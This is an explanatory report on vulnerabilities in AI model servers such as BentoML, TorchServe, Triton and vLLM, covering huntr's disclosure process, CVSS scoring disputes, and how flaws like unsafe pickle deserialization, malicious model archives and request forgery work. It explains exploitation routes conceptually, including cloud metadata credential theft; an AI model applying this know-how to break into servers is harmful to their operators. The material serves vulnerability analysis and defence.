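# Vulnerabilities in AI model servers reported through huntr: BentoML, TorchServe and similar software

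## Model servers, huntr and the route from report to CVE

A model server, or inference server, is a program that loads a trained machine-learning model and returns its outputs in response to requests from other computers on a network. TorchServe, for example, serves models built with the PyTorch library. Triton comes from the chipmaker NVIDIA, vLLM runs large language models, and BentoML is a Python framework for packaging a model with the code that serves it. All four are open source, so anyone can look for mistakes in their code. Between August 2023 and June 2026, the bug bounty platform huntr paid people to look for them. A bug bounty is a reward for reporting a security flaw privately, which gives the maintainers (the people or organisation responsible for a project's code and releases) time to fix it before attackers learn of it.

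### What happens to a prediction request

Suppose a shop's website uses a model to label photographs. The website, which is the client, sends the model server an HTTP request with a photograph in the body. The server converts the body's bytes into an object the program can work on, usually an array of numbers. It may rescale the array before passing it to the model, which sometimes runs in a separate process, such as the runner server in older BentoML designs. The model computes a score for each possible label. The server then converts the scores into bytes, usually as plain text, and returns them to the website.

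Outside data can reach a model server in three ways. The first is through requests, since anyone who can reach the server's address can send it bytes to decode. The second is through the model file. The server must load a trained model from disk or a download before it can answer prediction requests, and some model formats can hold code as well as numbers. The third is through the management interface, which adds, removes and configures models and is separate from the part of the server that answers prediction requests. If this interface is open to the network, an outsider may be able to choose which model file the server loads.

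Serialization turns an object in a program's memory into bytes, and deserialization rebuilds the object from those bytes. Pickle, Python's built-in serialization format, can run code during deserialization. A server that unpickles a stranger's bytes therefore has a remote code execution (RCE) flaw, which lets someone run their own commands on another machine over a network. Server-side request forgery (SSRF) lets an outsider make a server send requests to addresses the outsider chooses. It can arise when a server accepts a web address in place of a photograph and fetches whatever is there, including pages on an internal network that the outsider could not open directly.

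A CVE is an entry in the public catalogue of software vulnerabilities, identified by a year and a number. CVE-2024-2912, for example, is an insecure deserialization flaw in BentoML. CVSS rates the severity of a vulnerability from 0 to 10, but does not measure how likely an attack is. *Narratives Mislead* (Feng, Li and Zhang, 2026) describes how an assessor picks a value for each of eight metrics, from which a fixed formula calculates the score. Four metrics describe how hard the attack is: whether it works over a network, how complex it is, what privileges it needs, and whether a user has to do something first. One records whether the damage can spread beyond the security authority of the vulnerable component, and three record harm to confidentiality, integrity and availability. Scores from 0.1 to 3.9 count as low, 4.0 to 6.9 as medium, 7.0 to 8.9 as high, and 9.0 or more as critical.

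Severe flaws are not always exploited. The data site RadicalNotion.AI, in *What is the @huntr_ai CNA?*, counts 758 CVE records from huntr since 2023, 154 of them critical, and finds none in the US government's catalogue of flaws with known exploitation. That catalogue covers only attacks that somebody noticed and confirmed, so a flaw's absence from it is weak evidence that attackers haven't exploited it.

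### From report to CVE

Huntr's *Participation Guidelines* describe four steps. A researcher filled in a form, ideally with a working demonstration and the exact settings of the test installation. At that stage, only the researcher, the maintainers huntr had contacted and the site's administrators could read the report. The maintainers then accepted or rejected it; if they did not respond, huntr's staff aimed to decide within 45 days. If the report was accepted, the researcher received a bounty and, where appropriate, the flaw received a CVE. The next step was a patch, and huntr also paid the person who wrote it. Huntr automatically queued the report for publication 90 days after the researcher created it, unless the maintainers had made a reasonable request for more time.

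Protect AI (2024), the security company that then owned huntr, wrote that it had told maintainers about every flaw in its April 2024 vulnerability report at least 45 days before publishing it. That period refers only to the company's own round-up of findings, since the default time before publication for an individual huntr report was 90 days.

Huntr could issue CVEs itself because it was a CVE Numbering Authority, an organisation permitted to assign CVE identifiers. By Protect AI's account, it was the fifth largest in the world in 2022. It could therefore judge a report, pay for it, and write the entry in the public catalogue. Huntr promised to respect most requests from maintainers not to issue a CVE, but reserved the right to overrule them where a flaw put many users at serious risk.

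The guidelines also influenced which flaws reached the catalogue. Huntr would usually mark a report about a local library that loads pickle files as informational, unless the library had a built-in network component that let remote users upload such a file. It treated "blind" request forgery, in which the attacker never sees the reply, the same way. A small number of such flaws among huntr's CVEs would therefore be weak evidence that they are rare.

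Rewards depended on severity. Huntr's *pytorch / serve*, the page for TorchServe on the platform, listed $1,500 for a critical flaw, $750 for a high one, $125 for a medium one and $20 for a low one. Huntr had paid $1,500 for one report and $125 for another, both from 2024, and had marked a third informative and paid nothing for it. (The page does not include ShellTorch, a better-known set of TorchServe flaws that the security firm Oligo published in 2023.) If huntr took its severity labels from the CVSS bands, a rise in score from 6.9 to 7.0 multiplied the TorchServe reward by six. Feng and colleagues show an example in which reading a single metric differently changes the score by as much as 1.4 points, so researchers and maintainers had good reason to argue about it.

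Researchers could wait months for a response to a report. The TorchServe page lists 115 days to a first interaction and 115 days for a review, though it covers only three reports. Both figures exceed the 45 days within which huntr's staff were supposed to step in and the 90 days after which publication was the default. Ayala and Garcia (2025) collected 6,427 huntr reports for *Towards Understanding Bug Bounties for AI/ML Open-Source Vulnerabilities in GitHub Repositories* and found that review of the AI-related ones took 85.7 days on average. Of the AI flaws with a severity rating, 49.5% still had no fix after disclosure, whereas 99.7% of flaws in other open-source software had one. Ayala and Garcia take the gap as a sign that AI flaws are harder to patch. But their comparison reports date from 2021 to 2023, so those flaws had more time to be fixed, and difficulty may explain only part of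 the gap.

### Paid early access

Adam Nygate founded huntr in 2020 as a bounty platform for open-source software in general. Protect AI bought it in August 2023 and narrowed it to AI and machine learning. On 22 July 2025, Palo Alto Networks, a much larger security company, announced that it had completed its purchase of Protect AI (Palo Alto Networks, 2025).

Novinson (2023) reported in DataBreachToday that when Protect AI bought huntr, it expected its customers to learn of exploits weeks before the public did. The company later built a vulnerability database called Sightline on huntr's findings, free to browse but with a paid tier. Sightline's front page, Protect AI's *The First AI/ML Supply Chain Vulnerability Database*, advertised that paying customers got an average of 31 days' warning. The entry for the BentoML flaw, Protect AI's *Remote Code Execution via Insecure Deserialization in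 BentoML* (2024), lists premium access from 25 March 2024 and public access from 16 April, 22 days later.

This gave Protect AI a commercial interest in the process it ran. A subscription was worth more if researchers reported more flaws and if each flaw stayed out of public view for longer. The company also controlled the staff who could validate a report and issue its CVE. Protect AI described the early entries on the front page as flaws that already had a fix, which would let customers upgrade before everyone else. Its launch announcement for Sightline was less specific and offered enterprise customers "undisclosed findings". In both cases, people running the same server without a subscription had to wait for public disclosure.

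The dates do not show that Protect AI held back the BentoML flaw. According to GCVE (2024), a public vulnerability database, huntr reserved the CVE number on 26 March, a day after the premium date, and published the record on 16 April. The interval was shorter than the advertised average. It is also uncertain whether any customer read the entry in March. Protect AI did not announce Sightline until 6 May, although it had planned to feed huntr's findings into an earlier product, AI Radar, from autumn 2023.

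### The end of the open-source programme

In mid-2026 huntr replaced its bounties for open-source software with competitions in which people try to trick AI agents in a test environment. According to huntr's FAQ on the change, the programme took no new reports after 30 June 2026. On 31 July huntr locked all reports it had not finished processing, which stay private and earn no bounty. Researchers and maintainers kept access to their past reports until 30 August, and huntr would not guarantee access after the end of October. A separate programme for flaws in model file formats stayed open for the time being. Huntr advised maintainers to move to other channels, such as GitHub's private reporting system.

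Huntr blamed the burden on maintainers, who had to triage the reports, or sort the real flaws from the rest. Its announcement, *Stop Writing Reports, Start Breaking AI*, also cites slow triage, duplicate reports and arguments over CVSS scores. The burden was real, since open-source maintainers have often lacked both a background in security and money to pay for bug hunting (Ayala, Ngo and Garcia, 2025, *A Deep Dive Into How Open-Source Project Maintainers Review and Resolve Bug Bounty Reports*).

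The Apache Software Foundation, the non-profit behind the Apache web server and many other projects, stopped accepting reports through huntr. Its undated notice, *huntr.com discontinued*, gives the reason that "the volume exploded and the quality imploded". By then most reports reaching the foundation from any source involved a large language model in some way, but it found huntr's especially sloppy. It also complained that huntr had no good programming interface for managing reports and had not answered when told of the decision.

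Both accounts describe maintainers with too much to read, but huntr blamed the bounty format and did not mention machine-written reports, while Apache treated those reports as a main cause. Apache's notice does not mention the closure, so it cannot show that such complaints led to it. Other programmes were in similar trouble, however. *The end of the curl bug-bounty* (2026) announced that the programme for curl, a widely used tool for transferring data, would stop on 31 January. *AI slop submissions force Google to freeze its open-source bug bounty* (Markovic, 2026) reported that Google stopped taking product vulnerability reports in its open-source programme in October, after a surge of invalid AI-generated submissions. Huntr set one "hard rule" of humans only for one of its new competitions, Huntr's *Inside Job* (2026).

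Huntr's *bentoml / openllm* lists six reports between 25 May and 6 June 2026 for OpenLLM, a tool from the makers of BentoML for running language models. The reward was $0 at every level of severity. Three of the six reports concern what looks like the same file-writing flaw, and huntr had marked two of those as duplicates. Some researchers may have been hurrying to beat the deadline, so this fortnight may not have been typical. The page also lists a report of a deserialization flaw that had been pending since June 2025. Unless someone processed that report before 31 July, it is now locked, and the public cannot learn whether the flaw was real.

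### What remains if the pages disappear

It is unconfirmed whether the old bounty pages still open. The menu on huntr's new site links to challenges, a blog and an FAQ, but not to bounties. The closure FAQ covers researchers' and maintainers' data but contains no promise about the public pages. When huntr dropped non-AI projects in 2023, it would not promise their maintainers access to old data after that November, yet Feng and colleagues collected public reports dating from the launch in 2020 up to March 2024. Many of the old pages apparently stayed online after the deadline, which is a mildly encouraging precedent.

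The BentoML CVE record contains a one-paragraph description, the affected versions, the score, and links to the huntr page and the code change that fixed the flaw. If the huntr page disappears, a reader can still work out what was wrong from the code change. That isn't possible with a record that cites only a huntr page. Losing the page also means losing the steps for reproducing the flaw, the settings under which it worked, and the researcher's case for its impact. Someone running the software could then no longer check whether their own installation was vulnerable or whether a later version fixed the flaw. The full report might also help explain why the BentoML record classifies the flaw under insecure default settings when its description refers to deserialization.

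Huntr's page for the critical TorchServe report shows no CVE. Protect AI says the maintainers responded by changing their security documentation, so there may be no code change to read. The vulnerability search engine Vulners also holds the text of some huntr reports. The US government's National Vulnerability Database repeats many CVE records, but Ayala and Garcia found that it lacked 44.4% of the CVEs for AI flaws in their collection.

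Not every prominent flaw in these servers was first reported through huntr. SecurityWeek's *Eight Vulnerabilities Disclosed in the AI Development Supply Chain* attributes the disclosure of CVE-2023-31036, a Triton flaw, to Protect AI. Protect AI elsewhere credited the huntr community with finding an RCE flaw in Triton, presumably the same one. BentoML published a request-forgery flaw, CVE-2025-54381, through GitHub, and the security company Tenable then found a way around the first patch. The table lists who reported the main BentoML, TorchServe and Triton flaws, with the year of the CVE or, if there is none, the year of the report.

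| Product | Identifier | Year | Reported through or by |
|---|---|---|---|
| BentoML | CVE-2024-2912 | 2024 | huntr |
| BentoML | CVE-2025-54381 | 2025 | GitHub advisory; Tenable for the patch bypass |
| TorchServe | No CVE (critical file-write report) | 2024 | huntr |
| TorchServe | CVE-2024-6577 | 2024 | huntr |
| TorchServe | CVE-2023-43654 (part of ShellTorch) | 2023 | Oligo |
| Triton | CVE-2023-31036 | 2023 | huntr, by Protect AI's account |

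## Insecure deserialization in BentoML and vLLM

Pickle is dangerous because it can make Python call functions while rebuilding an object. A plain data format such as JSON can hold only text, numbers, lists and a few other simple values, so a program that reads it gets back only data. A pickle is closer to a list of instructions that Python follows in order, such as making a list and then putting numbers in it. One kind of instruction tells Python to look up a function by name and call it with certain arguments. Copying an object's contents is sometimes not enough to restore it, so the author of a class can write a special method that specifies which function Python should call to rebuild the object.

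An attacker can use the same method to name a function that runs operating-system commands, as Checkmarx's *CVE-2025-27520 Critical RCE In BentoML Has Fewer Affected Versions Than Reported* explains. The server doesn't need a copy of the attacker's class, since the pickled bytes contain the function's name and arguments. Python calls the function while it is rebuilding the object, so a check on the finished object comes too late. The command runs with the server process's permissions.

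Developers of Python model servers still have good reasons to like pickle. Many models take arrays from the NumPy library or data frames (tables with named columns) from the pandas library. Pickle comes with Python and can restore both in one line of code, including their number types, shapes and column labels. JSON has no equivalent array type. A colour photograph of 224 by 224 pixels is an array of 150,528 numbers, and a client using JSON has to write each number as text, which the server then converts back. A newer version of pickle can also pass large blocks of memory without copying them. BentoML's *Releases* lists support for this version in BentoML 1.2.8.

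All of this is reasonable when the same program writes and reads the bytes. BentoML's mistake in 2024 was to let outsiders write them.

### CVE-2024-2912: what BentoML accepted

An HTTP request usually has a Content-Type header that identifies the format of its body. BentoML used this header to choose a decoder, and it recognised its own content type for pickle. The sender of a request could therefore choose pickle, the unsafe decoder.

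The flaw exposed every valid endpoint (a web address at which the server offers an operation), whatever its purpose, because BentoML decoded the request body in shared code before calling the developer's function. When the same weakness returned in 2025, the advisory reproduced in OSV's *GHSA-33xw-247w-6hmc* (2025) demonstrated it on a text-summarising service that expects a list of strings and has no use for pickle. The tester had set up the service by following BentoML's official instructions, and the attack needed no login.

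Miggo's *CVE 2024 2912* traces the 2024 fix to a check in the function that handles requests to endpoints. After the change, BentoML's main service refused any request labeled as pickle. The release notes for version 1.2.5, which included the fix, do not mention a vulnerability, so a user who relied on them would have had little reason to upgrade quickly. The entry that appears to match is "disallow media type other than json for HTTP clients", which BentoML listed as a feature among dozens of other changes.

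The check covered only the main service. A BentoML application can have several services, with the main one taking outside requests and calling the others. Those internal services could still receive pickled data.

The flaw's CVSS score appears as both 9.8 and 10.0 because huntr changed one of its eight metrics. The change history in *CVE-2024-2912* (2024) shows that huntr first set the scope, which measures whether damage can spread beyond the vulnerable component, to "unchanged", then switched it to "changed" on 22 May 2024. With an unchanged scope, the formula adds 3.9 for ease of attack to 5.9 for harm, which gives 9.8. With a changed scope, the harm figure rises to 6.0, and the formula multiplies the sum by 1.08 and caps the result at 10. Averlon's *CVE-2024-2912* still shows the older score.

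Huntr's record gives no reason for the change. An attacker who can run commands may well be able to damage more than BentoML itself, but that is also true of CVE-2024-9070, a later BentoML flaw that huntr scored at 9.8 with the scope unchanged. The extra 0.2 is therefore weak evidence that the first flaw was more dangerous.

Databases also disagree about which versions had the flaw. Huntr's record, as GCVE reproduces it, lists 1.2.0 to 1.2.4. Protect AI named only 1.2.2, which is probably the version the researcher tested. Miggo lists everything before 1.2.5, a cautious choice when nobody has checked the older code. Huntr's starting point is plausible because BentoML's notes for 1.2.3 refer to a "new API", and the flawed code may have arrived with it. Even if older versions lack this flaw, they had a similar weakness in the runner server.

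### The 2024 fix disappears

Three more reports of unsafe unpickling in BentoML became public between 20 March and 9 April 2025. The table lists them with the first report. The version range for CVE-2024-2912 comes from huntr, and the one for CVE-2025-27520 comes from Checkmarx.

| CVE | Where BentoML unpickled outside data | Affected versions | Fixed in | Reported by |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CVE-2024-2912 | Public endpoints | 1.2.0 to 1.2.4 | 1.2.5 | A researcher through huntr |
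| CVE-2024-9070 | Runner server, requests with several arguments | Up to at least 1.4.5 | No release named | A researcher through huntr |
| CVE-2025-27520 | Public endpoints | 1.3.8 to 1.4.2 | 1.4.3 | c2an1, through GitHub |
| CVE-2025-32375 | Runner server, requests with one argument | 1.0.0a1 to before 1.4.8 | 1.4.8 | SeaWind, through GitHub |

CVE-2025-27520 was a recurrence of the 2024 flaw. The vulnerable line was in serde.py, which contains BentoML's serialization and deserialization code, and an attacker could reach it by the same route as before. Checkmarx traced the removal of the 2024 check to a code change in version 1.3.8. BentoML restored a block on the pickle content type in version 1.4.3.

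The advisory gives an earlier starting point, 1.3.4. Snyk's *Deserialization of Untrusted Data Affecting bentoml package* (2025) agrees with Checkmarx on 1.3.8, although Snyk may have adopted Checkmarx's finding. Either starting point leaves a run of safe versions after 1.2.5, which implies that BentoML lost a working fix. Checkmarx's starting point is better supported because it rests on a specific change to the code. It is unknown why a developer removed the check. The 2024 release notes had presented it as a feature, and somebody tidying the code later may not have realised it was a security measure.

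Snyk credits the flaw's discovery to a researcher who uses the name c2an1. Some news coverage credited Checkmarx instead, but Checkmarx's article analyzes an existing advisory. According to OSV's *CVE-2025-27520* (2025), which also links to an advisory on BentoML's GitHub page, GitHub assigned the CVE. Huntr can therefore be credited with the 2024 discovery but not this one.

The two flaws have very different scores in EPSS, a daily estimate of the probability that somebody will observe attempts to exploit a flaw within the next 30 days. Snyk showed 65% for CVE-2025-27520, while GCVE showed 1.5% for CVE-2024-2912 in August 2026. The figures may come from different dates, so the comparison is rough. TheEPSS scores differ even though both flaws involved the same weakness and attack route, and the CVSS scores suggest that the 2024 flaw was slightly worse.

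### The runner server

In older BentoML designs, the public-facing process passed each request's data to the runner server, which also used pickle. The runner server handled requests with one argument differently from requests with several, but both code paths called an unsafe decoder.

A researcher reported the path for several arguments through huntr, which reserved the number CVE-2024-9070 in September 2024 and published the record six months later. The path for one argument was assigned CVE-2025-32375. In that path, the request specified the type and format of its data. The default format for NumPy arrays and pandas data frames was pickle, according to the advisory in CIRCL's *GHSA-7v4r-c989-xh26* (2025). Yokoyama's article *BentoML's runner server RCE* credits the discovery to the researcher SeaWind. GitHub assigned this CVE as well, according to the GCVE record (2025).

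It is unclear whether BentoML ever fixed CVE-2024-9070. The description in huntr's record, reproduced by GCVE (2025), puts the flaw in versions up to 1.3.4.post1, but the record's affected-versions field extends to "latest" and no fix is named. GitLab's *CVE-2024-9070* (2025) extends the range to 1.4.5, links to the relevant file in that version, and states that no solution is available. OSV's *PYSEC-2026-295* (2026), which the Python community's advisory database added in June 2026, also ends the range at 1.4.5 and names no fixed version. So 1.3.4.post1 was probably the version the researcher tested, and the flaw remained in later versions.

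The 1.4.5 limit may only reflect the newest release when somebody at GitHub or GitLab reviewed the report, so it is not evidence of a fix in 1.4.6 either. The best candidate for a fix is 1.4.8, in which BentoML repaired the neighbouring path in the same file, but none of these databases links that release to CVE-2024-9070. In October 2025, six months after the CVE-2025-32375 advisory, huntr reclassified the flaw from command injection to unsafe deserialization but did not add a fixed version. Upgrading to at least 1.4.8 is advisable for anyone who still uses a runner server, though it may not close both paths.

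A copy of BentoML's *Security Policy* excludes pickle flaws in the runner service and in dependency services (the internal services that a main service calls), and describes these scenarios as "purely theoretical". The copy is undated, so BentoML may have written this after it accepted and fixed CVE-2025-32375.

The policy has some merit, because ordinary clients are not supposed to be able to reach the runner server. In the demonstration for CVE-2025-32375, the researcher started that server separately and set it to accept connections on every network interface. But an operator can expose the flaw with one setting, so "theoretical" is too strong a word for it. Yokoyama has written a module for Metasploit, a widely used toolkit for testing attacks, that exploits the flaw, so an attacker who finds an exposed runner server needs little skill.

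### Pickle between vLLM's own processes

When a large language model needs several graphics processors, sometimes in more than one machine, vLLM divides the work among processes that send Python objects to one another. Huntr published three reports about these internal messages on 20 March 2025, each with a score of 9.8. In all three, vLLM unpickles bytes that are supposed to come from another part of vLLM. An attacker would have to reach the internal channel, whereas CVE-2024-2912 required access only to the server's public address.

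**CVE-2024-9052** concerned a function in vLLM 0.6.0 that receives objects from other processes in a group. In a reply included in OSV's *GHSA-pgr7-mhp5-fgjp* (2025), the maintainers wrote that vLLM does not use the code in the way the report describes, and that the problem arises only if somebody exposes these internal functions to a network. They also said they had taken no part in analysing the report or deciding to assign a CVE. Huntr's rules allowed for this, though the maintainers did not explain in the reply how it happened.

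Huntr withdrew the CVE on 10 April, three weeks after publishing it, and OpenCVE's *CVE-2024-9052* (2025) shows its status as rejected. The withdrawal fits huntr's usual practice of marking reports about local pickle loading as informational. However, OSV's copy of the GitHub advisory, last modified in February 2026, still rated the flaw critical and listed every vLLM version up to 0.8.1 as affected. A company that scans its software against that copy could receive an urgent warning about a withdrawn CVE.

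CVE-2024-9053 is still in the catalogue. It concerns a component in vLLM 0.6.0 that receives instructions for the model engine and decodes them with cloudpickle, an extension of pickle that handles more kinds of Python object. The record at GCVE (2025) contains no reply from the maintainers and no fix. The US National Vulnerability Database also scored the flaw 9.8 in its own assessment, while Red Hat, which distributes vLLM to business customers, rated it low. GitLab's *CVE-2024-9053* (2025) lists versions up to 0.6.0 as affected and gives no solution.

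**CVE-2024-11041** is also still in the catalogue. A message queue in vLLM 0.6.2 unpickles whatever arrives on its sockets, the connection points programs use to exchange data. The record at GCVE (2025) again contains neither a reply nor a fix. vuln.today's *Vllm CVE-2024-11041* (2025) labels the flaw "Disputed", but this seems to refer to a disagreement over its severity and is not evidence that the maintainers have contested the report.

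Red Hat's *CVE-2024-11041* gives a preliminary severity score of 2.6, far below huntr's 9.8. Red Hat judged that an attack would be complex and would require some existing privileges and an action by a user. It rated the harm as a minor loss of integrity, with no loss of confidentiality or availability.

Neither score is convincing. Huntr assumed that any stranger on the network could easily send messages to the queue, but its record does not show that vLLM exposes the queue in normal use. Red Hat's harm figures are hard to reconcile with its description of the flaw as remote code execution, since someone who can run commands on a server can usually read its files and shut it down. Keeping huntr's other values but setting attack complexity to high gives 8.1, a rough alternative that accounts for both the difficulty of reaching the queue and the harm a successful attack could do.

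The maintainers' objection to CVE-2024-9052 rested on how vLLM used one particular function, so it may or may not apply to the other two reports. Each of those depends on whether a normal installation accepts connections to that channel from other machines, and the CVE records do not include this information.

### What each remedy leaves open

Blocking one route is the quickest repair, and BentoML chose it in both 1.2.5 and 1.4.3. Checkmarx considered the second patch low-risk for most users because few send pickled data. However, the unsafe decoder stays in the program and the block protects only that route, so the runner server remained vulnerable after both patches. A later edit can also remove the block, as happened in BentoML. An automated test that sends a harmless pickled object and checks that the server refuses it would have caught the removal before release.

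Checkmarx suggests that users who cannot upgrade add a similar block to a web application firewall, which inspects requests before they reach the server. Checkmarx warns that this is unlikely to remove the risk entirely.

**Replacing pickle with a data-only format** removes the cause. For an array of plain numbers, the sender needs to transmit only the numbers, their type and the array's shape. The format cannot express an instruction to call a function, so an attacker cannot hide one in the message. Such a format is less convenient and sometimes slower, because developers must write a conversion for each kind of object they want to send, and some Python objects have no simple equivalent. The server must still check what it receives. A false shape or an enormous array can crash a decoder that lacks the necessary checks, and a mistake in a decoder written in a language such as C may let an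 attacker run code.

A partial fix is to keep pickle but let it rebuild only objects on an approved list. This is safer than unrestricted pickle, but it is secure only if every function on the list is harmless whatever arguments an attacker chooses.

The vLLM maintainers' reply relies on keeping the channel off the network, and BentoML's policy on runner servers seems to rest on the same idea. An operator can make a process accept connections only from its own machine, or place several machines on a private network behind a firewall. This needs no change to the message format and works well while the settings are right. If somebody changes a setting or attaches the wrong machine to the private network, the flaw becomes exploitable again. Isolation also does little to stop an attacker who has already broken into one machine on that network from using the channel to take over the rest. Where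 vLLM runs across several machines, some of its messages have to cross a network anyway. The processes can then share a secret key, sign each message with it, and discard any message without a valid signature before unpickling it. This protects the channel until an attacker obtains the key.

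## Unsafe model loading and request forgery in TorchServe, Triton and BentoML

A server that never unpickles requests can still run an attacker's code if the attacker can choose which model it loads. A TorchServe model comes as an archive, a compressed file that contains Python files and the model's trained weights. One Python file may define the model's structure. Another, the handler, converts each request into input for the model and converts the output into a reply. TorchServe has to run this code because the weights alone do not specify how to process a photograph or a sentence.

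Anyone who can load an archive can therefore put their own commands in it. Kroll, a security consultancy, tested TorchServe in 2024 and ran code first through the file that defines the model and then through the file of trained weights, part of which was a pickle. Reading the Python files before loading an archive is thus not enough. Kroll compares loading a model from an outside source to running an unknown program. Operators often run such programs in a container, which separates them from the rest of the machine, but TorchServe's security policy warns that a container does not guarantee isolation from an untrusted archive.

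TorchServe's management interface also accepts a web address in place of a file, and TorchServe downloads the archive from that address. This is convenient for companies that keep their models in cloud storage. Without limits on the address, however, it is a request-forgery flaw, even if the server finds no usable model there.

### TorchServe's record on huntr

The critical TorchServe report on Huntr is dated 12 April 2024. It earned $1,500, Huntr's top reward, but lists no CVE. Its title describes remote code execution through full control over a file that TorchServe writes. Protect AI described what seems to be the same flaw in its April 2024 round-up. If an operator had exposed TorchServe to a network, a remote user could upload a model containing malicious code, which would run when the server deployed the model. The maintainers thought they could deal with this behaviour in the security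 documentation.

12 April is probably the date huntr published the report. If the researcher had filed it that day, Protect AI could not have given the maintainers its usual 45 days' notice.

Huntr's other paid report, CVE-2024-6577, has little to do with serving models. TorchServe's code included a script for uploading results to a bucket, a named storage area in Amazon's S3 service. According to the CVE record, MITRE's *Unclaimed S3 Bucket Usage in pytorch/serve* (2025), the script used a bucket name without checking who owned it. An outsider could register an unclaimed name and receive whatever the script uploads. Huntr scored the flaw 6.3, rating the harm low on all three measures and noting that an attack requires some action by a user. The script's name suggests it is a tool for the project's developers, so most people running TorchServe would have no reason to use it. The record lists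 every version up to "latest" as affected and names no fix.

The report that huntr marked informative came from a different researcher. It is titled "s3 bucket takeover" and dated five months earlier. It isn't clear whether both researchers found the same bucket. If they did, huntr rewarded the later report, perhaps because it explained the harm more convincingly.

### ShellTorch

Oligo reported the ShellTorch flaws directly to Amazon and Meta, which maintained TorchServe, in July 2023 and published them that October.

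Oligo's researchers installed TorchServe by following the official guide and found that its management interface accepted connections from any machine without a password. According to the documentation, only programs on the same machine could reach it, but the supplied configuration file opened it to every network interface. A start-up script for Docker, a common container system, printed the local-only address regardless of the real setting, so an operator who checked the documentation and this output would have had good reason to think the interface was closed.

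The next weakness, CVE-2023-43654, involved TorchServe's `allowed_urls` setting, which restricts where the server may download models from. The documentation listed the setting under performance tuning, and by default it allowed every address. An outsider who reached the management interface could therefore give TorchServe the address of a malicious archive, and TorchServe would download it and run the Python code inside.

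Oligo found another way to run code once the archive was on the server. Archives for workflows, which chain several models together, include a YAML configuration file. TorchServe read that file with a Java library, SnakeYAML, in a mode that let the file's author create almost any Java object. This flaw, CVE-2022-1471, is much the same mistake as unpickling untrusted data. An attacker did not need it, because the archive's handler file could already run code.

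TorchServe 0.8.2, released on 28 August 2023, fixed the YAML flaw. For the download flaw, it only added a warning for operators who left `allowed_urls` at its default. The US National Vulnerability Database entry, *CVE-2023-43654 Detail*, describes configuring the setting as the user's responsibility. It also lists no known workaround, though restricting `allowed_urls` would have been one.

Meta told SecurityWeek that the August patches had fixed the issues, "rendering the exploit chain described in this blog post moot". That is true of the YAML route but not of the simpler one, because an outsider who could reach the management interface of a 0.8.2 server with default settings could still make it load a malicious archive. SecurityWeek's *Critical TorchServe Flaws Could Expose AI Infrastructure of Major Companies* also reports that PyTorch's developers rated the download flaw high, while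 Oligo rated it critical.

Bruce Monroe of Intel's security response team raised this point on PyTorch's developer forum in *ShellTorch Patch Availability*, writing that 0.8.2 "just does a warning" and that Intel did not want to patch twice. A TorchServe developer answered that the release had patched all the major issues and that the complaint concerned missing documentation changes, which the team had since made. The new documentation and Docker examples bound the ports to the local machine. Those changes probably protected more new users than the warning did, but they couldn't protect servers already set up from the old examples.

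As of 4 October, the day after Oligo went public, Oligo, Amazon and Meta had seen no sign of attackers using ShellTorch, according to Vumetric's *Trio of TorchServe flaws means PyTorch users need an urgent upgrade* (2023). A module for the attack soon appeared in the Metasploit toolkit.

### Safer defaults, then no more patches

Kroll found two more flaws in tests in 2024. One let an attacker get around `allowed_urls`. According to GitLab's *CVE-2024-35198* (2024), an address containing ".." could fail the check and still leave the downloaded file in TorchServe's model folder, where the attacker could load it by name. The other flaw involved gRPC, an alternative to ordinary web requests for calls between programs. According to Fluid Attacks' *Sensitive information sent insecurely In torchserve*, TorchServe's two gRPC ports, one of them for management, accepted connections on every network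 interface by default. Operators who had closed the web version of the management interface could still have left the gRPC version open.

The table lists the TorchServe flaws that Oligo and Kroll reported. The archive-extraction flaw could cause TorchServe to extract files outside the intended folder. The affected versions in OSV's *CVE-2023-48299* include 0.8.2, so the flaw was still present in the release that Meta said had resolved the matter.

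| Flaw | Identifier | Reported by | Response |
|---|---|---|---|
| Management interface open to the network | None | Oligo | New documentation and Docker examples, autumn 2023 |
| Model downloads from any address | CVE-2023-43654 | Oligo | Warning in 0.8.2 |
| Unsafe reading of YAML files | CVE-2022-1471 | Oligo | Fixed in 0.8.2 |
| Archive files written outside their folder | CVE-2023-48299 | Oligo | Fixed after 0.8.2 |
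| Way around `allowed_urls` | CVE-2024-35198 | Kroll | Fixed in 0.11.0 |
| gRPC ports open to the network | CVE-2024-35199 | Kroll | Fixed in 0.11.0 |

Version 0.11.1, released on 18 July 2024, changed TorchServe's defaults. The server now creates separate secret tokens for management and prediction when it starts, and rejects calls that lack the right one. It also blocks requests to register or delete models while it is running. PyTorch's *Model API Control* explains that somebody might otherwise upload malicious code in the form of a model, or delete a model in use. An operator can switch either protection off.

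It is less certain whether 0.11.1 still accepts archives from any address. Kroll wrote that the new version would not load remote models unless the operator had set `allowed_urls`, but according to TorchServe's security policy, which covers the same version, it accepts all addresses by default. This conflict matters mainly to operators who turn registration back on, and they should set `allowed_urls` themselves.

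These protections arrived about a year before the project ended. The last code change was on 6 August 2025, according to the data site ecosyste.ms, and an automated check on 11 August found the repository archived, which makes it read-only. According to a notice on PyTorch's *TorchServe* page, no bug fixes or security patches are planned. The security policy carries the same notice directly above a table that still marks 0.11.1 as supported, which could easily mislead a hurried reader.

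### Triton's file overwrite

Triton's CVE-2023-31036 also involved loading models, but only affected servers where the operator had enabled a mode that lets engineers swap models without a restart. In that mode, an attacker could send the model-loading interface a file path that led out of the intended folder. According to Protect AI, the attacker could then overwrite files and use this to achieve remote code execution.

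The flaw exists only when someone starts Triton with this non-default option, according to NVD's *CVE-2023-31036 Detail* (2024). GCVE (2024) lists all versions before 2.40 as affected. Protect AI called the flaw critical, but SecurityWeek reported a score of 7.5, which counts as high.

The Triton flaw is easier to classify as a vulnerability than TorchServe's. An operator who turns on model swapping agrees to let some people load models, but wouldn't expect the option to let those people overwrite other files on the machine. NVIDIA could fix the path handling and keep the feature, whereas TorchServe's maintainers could not stop archives from running code without defeating the archives' purpose.

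### Borrowing the server's place in the network

Request forgery can let an outsider get past a company's firewall by making the model server send requests for them. The firewall may block outsiders from internal databases and control panels but allow requests from the model server. Some of those services require no password because their operators assume that only insiders can reach them. Even when a request fails, an error or a delay may show whether a machine exists at that address.

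On a rented cloud machine, the most valuable target is often the metadata service, an internal address where programs on the machine can get temporary credentials for the company's cloud account. An attacker with these credentials may be able to read stored files or start new machines, depending on what the account allows. The attack does not work everywhere, because cloud providers can require a special header that a plain download would not include.

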